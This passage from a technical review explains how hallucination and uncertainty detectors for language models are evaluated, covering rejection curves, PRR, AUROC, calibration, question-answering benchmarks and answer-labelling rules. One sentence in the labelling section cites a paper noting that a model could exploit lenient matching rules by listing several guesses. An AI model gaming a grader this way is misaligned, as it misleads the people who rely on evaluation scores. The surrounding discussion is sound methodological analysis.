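A rejection curve shows what a user gains by discarding the most uncertain outputs. As *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) sets out for programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, the researcher sorts the $n$ outputs from least to most uncertain, discards some from the uncertain end and takes the mean quality of the rest. If $k$ outputs remain, that mean is

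$$M_k = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_k}{k},$$

where $q_1$ is the quality of the least uncertain output, $q_2$ that of the next, and so on. If quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $M_k$ is the accuracy of the remaining answers.

| Answers discarded | Accuracy, detector's order | Accuracy, perfect order | Expected accuracy, random order |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
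| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Accuracy falls at the second step because the detector discards C, which is right, and keeps B, which is wrong. The averages in the last row serve as the areas under the three curves. The prediction rejection ratio compares the detector's gain over random order with the largest possible gain:

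$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{detector}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}} = \frac{0.667 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 0.57.$$

A PRR of 1 means the detector ranks outputs perfectly, and 0 means it ranks them no better than random. A negative value means that discarding outputs at random would work better than following the detector.

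Papers differ in how much of the curve they include. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses all of it, but the published tables of Vashurin and colleagues stop once half the outputs have been rejected. *ReDAct* (2026), which concerns AI agents that defer when unsure, also stops at 50%, on the grounds that excessive rejection can artificially inflate quality. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) mentions reports of distorted results beyond that point. The far end of the curve is calculated from very few outputs (only A in the example), and few users would discard most of what a model writes.

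Other cut-offs depend on the dataset. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses the first 10% of the curve for one speech dataset and the first 30% for another, to reflect the proportion of hallucinations in each. The choice can change the PRR considerably. If the curve in the example stops after two discarded answers, the detector's average is 0.56 and the perfect detector's is 0.72, so PRR drops from 0.57 to 0.25. PRRs from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same range.

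### When only the share of errors changes

Tasks differ in difficulty, so a model may get 10% of its outputs wrong on one dataset and 90% on another. An example with 20 answers can isolate the effect of this difference if only the numbers of right and wrong answers change. The detector always gives half of the right answers a score of 0.1 and the other half 0.6, and it always gives half of the wrong answers 0.3 and the other half 0.9.

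| Share wrong | AUROC | AUPRC | Area under rejection curve | PRR |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

(The middle PRR differs from the earlier 0.57 because 20 answers give the curve finer steps than four.)

AUROC doesn't change, since it compares each wrong answer with each right one regardless of how many there are. AUPRC rises steeply with the share of errors, although the detector is no better. The area under the rejection curve falls, mostly because the model is less accurate. PRR corrects for most of this. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, prefer PRR because it is resilient to imbalance, and *PropUQ-MAS* says the normalisation makes the metric independent of base accuracy. Strictly, only the fixed points are independent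 of it, 0 for random order and 1 for perfect order. Between them PRR can still change, as it does here from 0.64 to 0.54.

Vashurin and colleagues tested a detector called claim-conditioned probability on individual claims in biographies. On English text from Mistral 7B, where 20.5% of claims were unsupported, it had an AUROC of 0.74 and an AUPRC of 0.46. On Russian text from Vikhr 7B, where 58.6% were unsupported, its AUROC was lower, at 0.67, but its AUPRC was much higher, at 0.80. The difference in AUPRC mainly reflects the larger share of unsupported claims in the Russian text.

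AUPRC also depends on which outputs count as the positives, the class the detector should find. If correct answers are the positives instead of wrong ones, the 0.59 and 0.97 in the table swap. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) seems to use correct answers. For sequence probability with the small model Qwen3-1.7B on the maths dataset GSM8K, it reports an average accuracy of about 2% along the rejection curve and an AUPRC of about 3%. With wrong answers as the positives, the AUPRC would have been close to 100%. The same detector's AUPRC rose from 29.9% on TriviaQA to 62.6% on the programming dataset HumanEval, even though its AUROC fell from 67.6% to 56.1%.

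AUROC can still vary with a dataset's difficulty. It stays constant only if the scores within each class keep the same distribution, and a harder dataset usually changes those distributions too. When researchers pool the outputs of several tasks, the scores may also distinguish one task from another rather than errors from correct outputs.

### Yes-or-no labels and graded quality

AUROC and AUPRC require every output to be labelled either right or wrong. That suits a trivia answer better than a translation, which can be excellent, clumsy or partly wrong. Researchers often score translations with an automatic quality metric, and they have to choose a cut-off between right and wrong before they can compute AUROC.

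Suppose A, B, C and D are now four translations with the same uncertainty scores as before, and a quality metric rates them 0.90, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.60.

- With a cut-off of 0.70, only D is an error. It has the highest uncertainty, so AUROC is 1.
- With a cut-off of 0.80, B and D are errors, and AUROC is 0.75 as before.
- With a cut-off of 0.85, B, C and D are errors. All three score above A, and AUROC is 1 again.

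Neither the translations nor the detector's scores changed. Vashurin and colleagues object that papers have chosen the cut-off quite arbitrarily, so their results cannot be compared with each other.

PRR needs no cut-off because it can average the quality ratings directly. As the detector discards D, C and B in turn, mean quality goes from 0.765 to 0.82, 0.82 and 0.90. In perfect order it would go from 0.765 to 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90. The PRR is 0.86, so confusing two translations of similar quality lowers the score only a little. The same mistake lowered PRR to 0.57 with yes-or-no labels and a cut-off of 0.80.

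*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses both binary labels and continuous grades to evaluate detectors on long factual answers. It grades each answer from 0 to 1 based on how many of its claims have support and how much supported information it contains. For AUROC, the study counts any answer graded below 0.5 as an error, so answers graded 0.49 and 0.51 get different labels, while those graded 0.51 and 0.95 get the same one. For PRR, it keeps the original grades.

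PRR still depends on the metric used to rate the outputs, even when quality is graded. Adding a constant to every rating, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves PRR unchanged, but a metric that orders or spaces the outputs differently can change it a great deal. In Vashurin and colleagues' French-to-English translation tests with Mistral 7B, mean token entropy had a PRR of 0.42 when the ratings came from COMET, a model trained to score translations, and 0.14 when they came from AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports another.

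### Performance at a chosen threshold

AUROC, AUPRC and PRR average a detector's performance over many possible thresholds, but a working system uses only one, and the average can hide how well the detector performs there. Kang and colleagues therefore separate threshold-independent metrics from threshold-dependent ones such as accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

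Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ in which outputs they separate. The first might score half of the wrong outputs above every correct output, but score the other half no differently from correct ones. The second might score half of the correct outputs below every wrong output, but score the other half no differently from wrong ones.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
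| Errors caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 50.5% | 2% |
| Errors caught at a 10% false-positive rate | 55% | 20% |
| False-positive rate needed to catch 95% of errors | 90% | 47.5% |

AUROC does not distinguish Detector 1 from Detector 2, but the two suit different uses. Detector 1 is better for a chatbot that interrupts its users with warnings, because such a chatbot can tolerate few false alarms. Detector 2 would be more useful to a hospital that wants to clear some answers safely and send the rest to a specialist.

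Some papers therefore report a point on the curve as well as the area under it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) gives recall at a 10% false-positive rate, and *D²HScore* (2025) defines the false-positive rate at 95% recall. A detector that does better on one of these measures can do worse on the other, as the table shows.

*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, compared detectors on 20 hallucinations that annotators had found in authentic reviews. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task caught all 20 at a false-positive rate of 22.1%, while Claude Opus 4.7, which was only prompted, caught 17 at 0.3%. At those rates, 1,000 items without hallucinations would produce 221 false alarms from Qwen and 3 from Claude. Whether catching three more hallucinations justifies the extra checking depends on how much harm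 a missed one would do.

Precision at a given recall is closer to what users experience, but like AUPRC, it depends on how common errors are. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tests detectors on medical question answering. For the model PMC-LLaMA, precision stayed near 0.74 even when the detector caught 90% of the hallucinations, and for Llama-3.1 it was lower. Yet on MedMCQA exam questions, the detection score was 0.859 for Llama-3.1 and only 0.600 for PMC-LLaMA. One possible explanation is that PMC-LLaMA hallucinates more, so even a poor detector is often right when it flags an answer.

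Bakman and colleagues chose the threshold on 500 labelled answers so as to catch a target share of errors, then measured the share caught on 1,000 TriviaQA answers. They repeated this for targets from 0 to 100% and averaged the differences between the target and measured shares. For Llama-3-8B, P(True) missed the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the 500 answers also came from TriviaQA, but by 25.5 points when they came from GSM8K. Semantic entropy was more stable, missing by 3.5 and 7.3 points respectively. Stated confidence missed by 17.2 points even without a change of dataset.

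Taking the threshold from a more closely matched dataset did not always help. For GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy missed the target by 6.0 points with a threshold from TriviaQA, but by only 2.9 points with one from Natural Questions, another trivia dataset. If the model made few mistakes on TriviaQA, the 500 answers may have contained too few errors to set the threshold precisely.

### Calibration

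Calibration is a separate property from ranking. A score is calibrated if it matches the probability that an output is wrong, so that about 30% of the outputs with a score of 0.3 are wrong. The betting rule of Terven and colleagues requires a calibrated score.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts outputs into bins by score, often ten as in *HalluScan* (2026), and compares the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that are wrong:

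$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert e_b - \bar{s}_b\rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin $b$, $e_b$ the share of them that are wrong and $\bar{s}_b$ their average score. With two bins, split at 0.5, A and B have an average score of 0.2 and C and D an average of 0.75. Half the answers in each bin are wrong, so the gaps are 0.3 and 0.25 and the ECE is 0.275. With ten bins, each answer has a bin to itself and the ECE rises to 0.375. The statistic thus depends partly on the number of bins, especially in small samples.

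A detector can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Dividing all four scores by ten leaves AUROC at 0.75 and PRR at 0.57, but makes the scores far too low as probabilities of error. Conversely, because half the answers here are wrong, a detector that scored every answer 0.5 would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5.

The method with the lowest calibration error (ECE) can also be the worst at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC). When Ou and colleagues compared 16 methods on TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B, eccentricity had the lowest ECE, 40.6%, and also the lowest AUROC, 36.6%, which is well below chance. BSDetector had the highest AUROC, 72.3%, and an ECE of 57.4%.

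A related statistic, rank-calibration error, measures how far outputs depart from the expected pattern that higher uncertainty goes with lower expected quality. The uncertainty scores need not be probabilities, and quality can be scored on a scale.

#### From raw scores to probabilities

Many raw scores are not on a probability scale. For example, semantic entropy can exceed 1, and EigenScore can be negative. Vashurin and colleagues compare several ways to convert raw scores to a confidence between 0 and 1, all of which use examples held out from the final test. Linear scaling maps the range of scores in those examples onto the range 0 to 1, while quantile scaling uses a score's rank among them. Neither method takes the quality of the outputs into account, so outputs given a confidence of 0.8 may not be correct 80% of the time.

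Their two calibrated versions do use output quality. The binned method groups held-out outputs into bins by uncertainty and gives each new output the average quality of its bin as its confidence score. This can change the ranking, because a bin of more uncertain outputs receives more confidence than the bin below it if its average quality is higher. In their tests, binning lowered the PRR of the count of distinct meanings by 0.375. It raised the PRR of P(True) by 0.784, presumably because the raw P(True) scores often ranked worse outputs above better ones and the bins corrected this.

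The isotonic method fits a curve on which confidence never rises as uncertainty increases. Suppose the four answers from the beginning were the held-out data. Their quality, in order of increasing uncertainty, is 1, 0, 1 and 0. Quality rises from B to C, so the method replaces these two with a single point at their average uncertainty, 0.45, and average quality, 0.5, then joins the points with straight lines. A new answer with an uncertainty of 0.6 lies a third of the way from that point to D, so it gets a confidence of 0.33. Four examples are far too few in practice, but the procedure is the same for thousands.

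The isotonic curve preserves order, so it hardly affects ranking. PRR changed by no more than 0.001 for all but one of the methods that Vashurin and colleagues list, and by 0.031 for the other. Both calibrated versions matched output quality better than linear or quantile scaling did for almost all detectors.

The accuracy of such a conversion depends on how closely the held-out data match the outputs it is later used on. In the 20-answer example, a score above 0.5 means a 10% chance of error when 10% of all answers are wrong, and a 90% chance when 90% are. AUROC is 0.75 in both cases, but a conversion fitted to one would be badly wrong on the other. Vashurin and colleagues fitted their conversions on a mixture of all their datasets and tested them on a similar mixture, so their calibration results are averages over tasks, and errors on any one task could be large.

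## How are detectors tested on trivia and reading comprehension?

AUROC and PRR need outputs with a label or a grade, which are easy to obtain for question answering. Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on this task because answers are easier than summaries to check for correctness without expensive human judgement. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues divide question answering into six formats, including multiple choice, conversation and questions that draw on several documents. The formats differ in whether the model has to remember the answer or find it in a text, and in whether it words the answer freely or picks a letter. These differences affect how much information a detector can use.

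### Answers from memory

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,956 questions with answers, collected from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question is about the genre in which the American Callan Pinckney's "eponymously named system" became a best-selling book and video franchise. The answer is fitness. Most answers are a word or a short phrase, and in a sample of 200, 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles. Joshi and colleagues meant the dataset to test reading and supplied about six documents per question. Kuhn and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues left the documents out, so their models had to answer from memory.

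NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google Search, such as "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" (Zone Improvement Plan). Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, made it from a larger collection called Natural Questions. They kept only questions with short answers, dropped answers of more than five tokens and discarded the source documents, which left 3,610 test questions. Lee and colleagues note that trivia writers, who know the answers to their questions, often include hints, whereas the people who typed these queries did not know the answers. For example, one TriviaQA item asks what the "author of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz" called his home in Hollywood. Search queries usually give less help, so a model may also be unsure what the question means.

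BioASQ, from an annual life-sciences challenge, tests specialist knowledge. One life-science question in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments asks for the function of the protein STARD10, which transports lipids. Llama 2 Chat 70B answered that it inhibits a signalling pathway called mTOR. In further samples, the model said the protein was involved in cell movement, meiosis or the breakdown of fats. Sampling is best at detecting this kind of error, because the model gave a different guess each time.

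*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans attribute this to models learning the false answers from human writing. The benchmark is much harder for methods like semantic entropy, which can miss these answers because a model may repeat them in every sample.

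### Answers from a supplied text

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) hired online workers to write up to five questions about each of thousands of paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The workers highlighted each answer in the paragraph, so every reference answer is a phrase from the text. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The first version has 107,785 questions. At least two more workers independently marked the answer to each development and test question, so detector studies can use several acceptable wordings.

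CoQA has about 127,000 questions from 8,000 conversations. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018), in *CoQA*, paired workers to discuss a passage, with one asking questions and the other answering. The answerer highlighted the evidence in the passage and edited it into a natural reply. In one story, Jessica is turning 80 and expects her family to visit. The questions include "Who had a birthday?" (Jessica), "Did she plan to have any visitors?" (yes) and "How many?" (three). Answers average 2.7 words, and about a fifth are just "yes" or "no". Nearly 70% of a sample of questions depended on earlier turns, so the model needs the conversation as well as the passage.

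*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions written to require information from more than one paragraph. One asks for the earlier band of a member of the rock group Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" was due to come out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and another links Wood to the band Malfunkshun. In one version of the test, the model receives the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight others that a search program found using the question. Workers also marked the sentences that support each answer. If answers are labelled without checking them against these sentences, a lucky guess counts as correct.

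When a test supplies a passage, it measures whether an answer is faithful to the passage rather than whether it is factually correct. In SQuAD and HotpotQA, a faithful answer is usually also correct, because the passages come from Wikipedia. CoQA includes children's stories and literature, so a faithful answer may not be a fact about the world. Jessica's age, for example, can be found only in the story. A model can answer a Wikipedia question from memory without using the passage, and the label does not show whether it did.

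#### SQuAD without its passages

Researchers often run SQuAD without the paragraphs, which makes it a test of recall instead of reading comprehension. Farquhar and colleagues did this because recent models made too few errors on their datasets for a useful study when given the passages. But the workers who wrote the questions had the paragraphs in front of them, and some questions make little sense without them. Lee and colleagues give an example that asks which AAA auto club, apart from the one in Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide". Without the paragraph, which presumably explains the divide, a model's answers may vary because the question is unclear, even if the model knows the subject well. A detector that recognises unclear questions would do well on such examples.

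The questions also cluster by topic. SQuAD's development set covers only 48 articles, so a random sample of 400 questions would include about eight per article. A model that knows little about one article's subject may get several of those eight wrong, so the sample provides less evidence than 400 unrelated questions would. Lee and colleagues advised researchers to stop using SQuAD to train and evaluate systems that search for their own evidence, because its questions come from so few articles.

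### Multiple choice

MMLU, the best-known multiple-choice set, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). Students collected them by hand from practice exams and other free online sources. One question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability.

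Sampling adds little on multiple-choice questions. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 nats, which a grey-box detector can calculate from a single pass. Ten samples would only estimate the same three probabilities, less precisely and with more computation. Grouping the answers by meaning adds nothing, since each letter has only one wording. Sampling becomes more informative if the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses, because the reasoning can differ between samples and lead to different letters.

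Lucky guesses also limit the score that a detector can reach. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40 at random, it will get 10 of those guesses right on average. A detector that perfectly separated knowledge from guesswork would still give these 10 the same score as the 30 wrong guesses, so its AUROC would be 0.93. With yes-or-no questions, it would be 0.88. Lucky guesses have little effect on free-form trivia questions, because a random answer is almost never right.

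In *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) tested token entropy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with about 12,000 questions, most of which have ten options. The answers were one or two tokens long. AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Mistral-Small-24B to 0.77 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. For Phi-4, AUROC was 0.73 on biology but only 0.55 on mathematics.

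Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors better when a question needs little reasoning, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Another language model judged which questions needed reasoning. For Phi-4, entropy's AUROC was 0.59 on questions that did not need reasoning and 0.56 on those that did. For the larger Qwen model, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76, so the choice of model made a much bigger difference than the type of question.

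The main datasets compare as follows:

| Dataset | Questions | Who wrote the questions | Text supplied in the original | Reference answer |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 95,956 | Trivia enthusiasts | Web pages and Wikipedia articles | Usually a name |
| NQ-Open | 91,535 | Users of Google Search | None | At most five tokens |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 107,785 | Online workers | One paragraph | Phrase from the paragraph |
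| CoQA | about 127,000 | Online workers in pairs | A passage and the conversation | 2.7 words on average |
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | Online workers | Two relevant paragraphs, often among others | Usually a name, date or number |
| MMLU | 15,908 | Writers of exams and textbooks | None | One of four letters |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | The researchers | None | Free text |

### The semantic-entropy experiments

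Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on about 8,000 questions each from CoQA, with its passages, and TriviaQA, without documents. They used four models from the open OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and sampled ten answers per question. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, was above 0.3. The results for the largest model were:

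| | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model's accuracy | 82.3% | 50.6% |
| Distinct meanings in ten samples, when the answer was right | 1.27 | 1.89 |
| Distinct meanings in ten samples, when the answer was wrong | 1.77 | 3.89 |
| AUROC of the number of meanings | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |

When the model was given a passage, its samples mostly agreed even when its answer was wrong. The number of different meanings among the samples was therefore a weak signal of error on CoQA, and the probabilities that semantic entropy also uses made more difference. The passage may not be the only reason, because the two datasets also differ in subject and question style.

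With the largest model, semantic entropy beat ordinary entropy, lexical similarity and P(True) on both datasets. Its lead grew with model size, and its lead over length-normalised entropy also grew with the number of samples. The best sampling temperature for both kinds of entropy was 0.5. Higher temperatures gave more varied samples but less accurate answers. Kuhn and colleagues point out that earlier work had run the entropy baseline at 1.0, which would have made the baseline look weaker than it was.

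Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open, BioASQ and SVAMP, a set of elementary maths problems. They drew 400 test questions from each and supplied no passages. Six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered in "a single brief but complete sentence", and GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference. The average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset was:

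- 0.790 for semantic entropy
- 0.698 for P(True)
- 0.691 for ordinary entropy with length normalisation
- 0.687 for a simple probe on the last hidden state

Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, which is stronger evidence than the average alone. Some features of the design probably increased its advantage, though. The answers were full sentences, which can be worded in many more ways than a name, and variation in wording distorts ordinary entropy but not semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues also ran a version with short answers. The probe was a logistic regression trained on only 400 questions from each dataset, so its result is weak evidence of what a larger or better-trained probe could do. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive when used with very capable models.

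Later comparisons kept much of this design, with free-form questions, several samples, a language model as labeller and AUROC as the main statistic. Li and colleagues follow it in OpenHalDet but add many more tasks. *The Origins of Stochasticity*, in which Ou and colleagues compare 21 methods, still uses TriviaQA as its factual dataset. Two similarity-graph scores, the degree matrix and the sum of eigenvalues, had the best overall results there, so semantic entropy can no longer be assumed to be the strongest method. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) had already criticised Kuhn and colleagues for introducing semantic entropy without proper theoretical grounding. It derives the score from the theory of uncertainty in classification and reports better results than existing methods on several question-answering tasks.

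### Ambiguous and unanswerable questions

Sampled answers can differ because the question has more than one right answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 SQuAD items and found that 6.1% had no unique answer or had an answer they disagreed with. One of these asks for "the main goal of criminal punishment", but the paragraph only calls crime control "a major goal". In a CoQA conversation about an election, "Who is his opponent?" has the reference answer "Ken Cuccinelli", but "A Republican candidate" would also be correct. A detector that groups answers by meaning would probably put these two in different groups and report uncertainty.

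Reddy and colleagues collected three more answers to each development and test question to allow for variation in how people answer. After each question, they showed the new worker the original answer and asked them to guess the original answer to the next question. This kept the conversation coherent and raised agreement between people by 5.4 points, but it also means the extra answers probably vary less than people's answers normally would.

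Ambiguous questions can raise a detector's AUROC as well as lower it. Lee and colleagues mention a question about the number of districts in Alabama. The reference answer is seven, the number of congressional districts, although the state also has legislative and school districts. Suppose a model answers seven in half of its samples and gives another valid figure in the rest, so the detector reports high uncertainty. If the model's main answer is seven, this counts as a false alarm. If it is the other figure, the answer is marked wrong, and the detector is credited with catching an error that the model did not make.

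Some reading comprehension datasets include questions that the passage does not answer, and the correct response is to say so. SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 of these questions, according to *Question Answering Survey* (2021), and they make up a third of the dataset. In CoQA the share is only 1.3%. Farquhar and colleagues used the older version of SQuAD because the added questions are meant to induce mistakes, and those mistakes are not necessarily arbitrary.

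A benchmark also needs a rule for refusals. In a separate experiment on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues assigned the highest possible uncertainty if more than half of the sampled answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown". This is reasonable if the fact exists and the model doesn't know it, but on an unanswerable question it would assign the highest uncertainty to the correct response. Li and colleagues use SQuAD 2.0 and exclude every output that their labeller classes as an abstention. If the labeller counts "the passage does not say" as an abstention, the AUROC excludes the model's correct responses to unanswerable questions but includes its incorrect ones.

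### Saturation and leakage

A dataset is saturated when models get nearly everything right, which leaves few errors for a detector to find. Farquhar and colleagues had already met this problem in 2024, when they removed the passages. HotpotQA's designers tried to prevent it by reserving the development and test sets for questions that their own model had not answered correctly with high confidence. Those questions were hard for systems of 2018 but may not be hard for current ones.

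AUROC estimates are less precise when few answers are wrong. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 on 400 questions, a common approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.04 if half the answers are wrong, ±0.09 if 10% are wrong and ±0.19 if 2% (eight answers) are wrong. Comparing two detectors on the same answers is somewhat more precise, but a difference of 0.1, such as the one between semantic entropy and competing detectors, would still be hard to establish from eight errors.

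Faulty questions also matter more as models improve. If about 6% of the items in a dataset are ambiguous or disputed and a model answers all the others correctly, any answer marked wrong would be to a questionable item. The benchmark would then mostly measure how well a detector predicts disputes over the reference answers.

Whether a dataset still produces enough errors depends on the model. Small open models, such as those in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, make plenty of errors on TriviaQA, and in that paper correct answers were scarce. The larger Qwen3-14B also made many errors on it in tests by Terven and colleagues. Ou and colleagues used models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek families, and Li and colleagues used Llama and Qwen. Their results do not show how many errors the strongest commercial models still make on these datasets.

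Leakage means that the test questions and answers were in a model's training data. A test of memory is meant to measure whether the model has learned the facts, not whether it was trained on the test. A model can learn from text about Callan Pinckney that she taught fitness, but if it was trained on the TriviaQA item about her, it may have learned only that this string of words goes with "fitness".

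There are good reasons to suspect leakage. The questions in TriviaQA and MMLU come from public websites. Joshi and colleagues excluded trivia sites when they gathered TriviaQA's documents, so that the answers would not be listed there, but a company that collects web text to train a model may not do the same. Sychev and colleagues note that slight changes to a question can greatly affect a model's accuracy, and say this is probably due to leakage and to training on a particular format. They infer this from the models' behaviour, and it doesn't show how many items a given model has seen. MMLU-Pro's new questions reduce the risk, although part of the set comes from the original MMLU.

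Leakage could distort a detector's score in either direction. Memorised answers are usually right, have high probability and barely vary between samples, so they are easy to separate from uncertain guesses. That would raise AUROC without making the detector better on new questions. But if a model has memorised most of the dataset, few errors remain and the AUROC estimate becomes imprecise. A probe can also learn to recognise familiar questions, which would help only as long as the test questions were also in the model's training data.

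## Who decides that an answer is wrong, and how does that change the results?

Before anyone can compute a detector's AUROC, each answer must be labelled right or wrong. Most studies have thousands of answers and use a program to label them, but different programs' labels often differ from each other and from people's labels. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), one detector had an AUROC of 0.85 under one labelling rule and 0.58 under another, on the same answers.

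### Labelling rules

The strictest rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring capitalisation. Containment is looser and accepts any answer that includes a reference answer.

ROUGE-L allows partial matches. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer $n$ and the reference $m$, the usual version of the score is

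$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{n+m}.$$

Two short examples show how this can go wrong with the cut-off of 0.3 that Kuhn and colleagues used.

*The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference was "1813", and the model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the twelve words matches, so the score is $2/13 = 0.15$ and the rule marks a correct answer wrong. When the reference is a single word, no answer longer than five words can score above 0.3.

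As a second example, suppose the reference is "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" and the model leaves out "not". Eight words match, so the score is $16/17 = 0.94$, and the rule accepts the answer even though it means the opposite of the reference.

| Rule | Correct answer in a long sentence | Wrong answer without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Wrong (error) | Wrong |
| Containment | Correct | Wrong |
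| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | Wrong (error) | Correct (error) |
| All reference words present, in order | Correct | Wrong |

The last rule, a version of ROUGE-L that ignores the length of the answer, gets both examples right, as does containment. But both rules would also accept the wrong answer "It came out in 1815, not 1813." Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, note that a model could exploit such a rule by listing several guesses. Rules that match words also miss synonyms. ROUGE-L gives "elevation" a score of 0 if the reference is "relief", although both correctly answer a question about what topographic maps show. It gives the wrong answer "23 episodes" a score of 0.5 if the reference is "24 episodes".

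Embedding scores compare meanings. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which tend to be similar for similar meanings. BERTScore uses an embedding for each token and pairs it with the closest one in the other text, while SentenceBERT uses one embedding for the whole text. Such a score might capture the similarity between "elevation" and "relief", but it would probably miss the dropped "not", because all the other words have identical counterparts.

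An entailment model should detect the missing "not", since the two sentences contradict each other. But a strict entailment rule marks the long answer wrong, because "1813" doesn't imply that Jane Austen wrote the book.

A capable LLM judge, such as the GPT-4 labeller in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, should label the Great Wall example correctly, but its label for the Jane Austen example may depend on whether the prompt allows extra details.

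Researchers usually check these rules against human labels, which also depend on the instructions annotators receive. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer was equivalent to the reference. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) let annotators consult outside sources and had them reject any answer with a false detail. An answer that gave the right year but the wrong author could pass under the first instructions and fail under the second.

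Cut-offs also differ between papers. Valjakka and colleagues found studies that required a ROUGE-L score of 0.3 and others that required 0.5, while cut-offs for embedding similarity ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. Some papers change the rule between datasets. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) labels SQuAD answers by word overlap but uses an LLM judge for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and BioASQ, so a difference between its SQuAD and TriviaQA results could come from the labelling method.

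### ROUGE-L compared with an LLM judge

*The Illusion of Progress* labels the same answers with two methods to test how much the choice of method matters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, without being given any passages. One set of labels came from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3, and the other came from GPT-4o mini, which was given the reference answers.

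The study compared six detectors. Two of them, LogDet and eRank, measure how widely the hidden states of a single answer spread out. The table gives AUROCs for two of the six combinations of model and dataset, including the one with the largest drop. The prompts for these results contained no example answers. The scores in the last row are based only on the length of the answer.

| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE-L | Mistral, NQ-Open: judge | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE-L | Llama, TriviaQA: judge |
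|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.636 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
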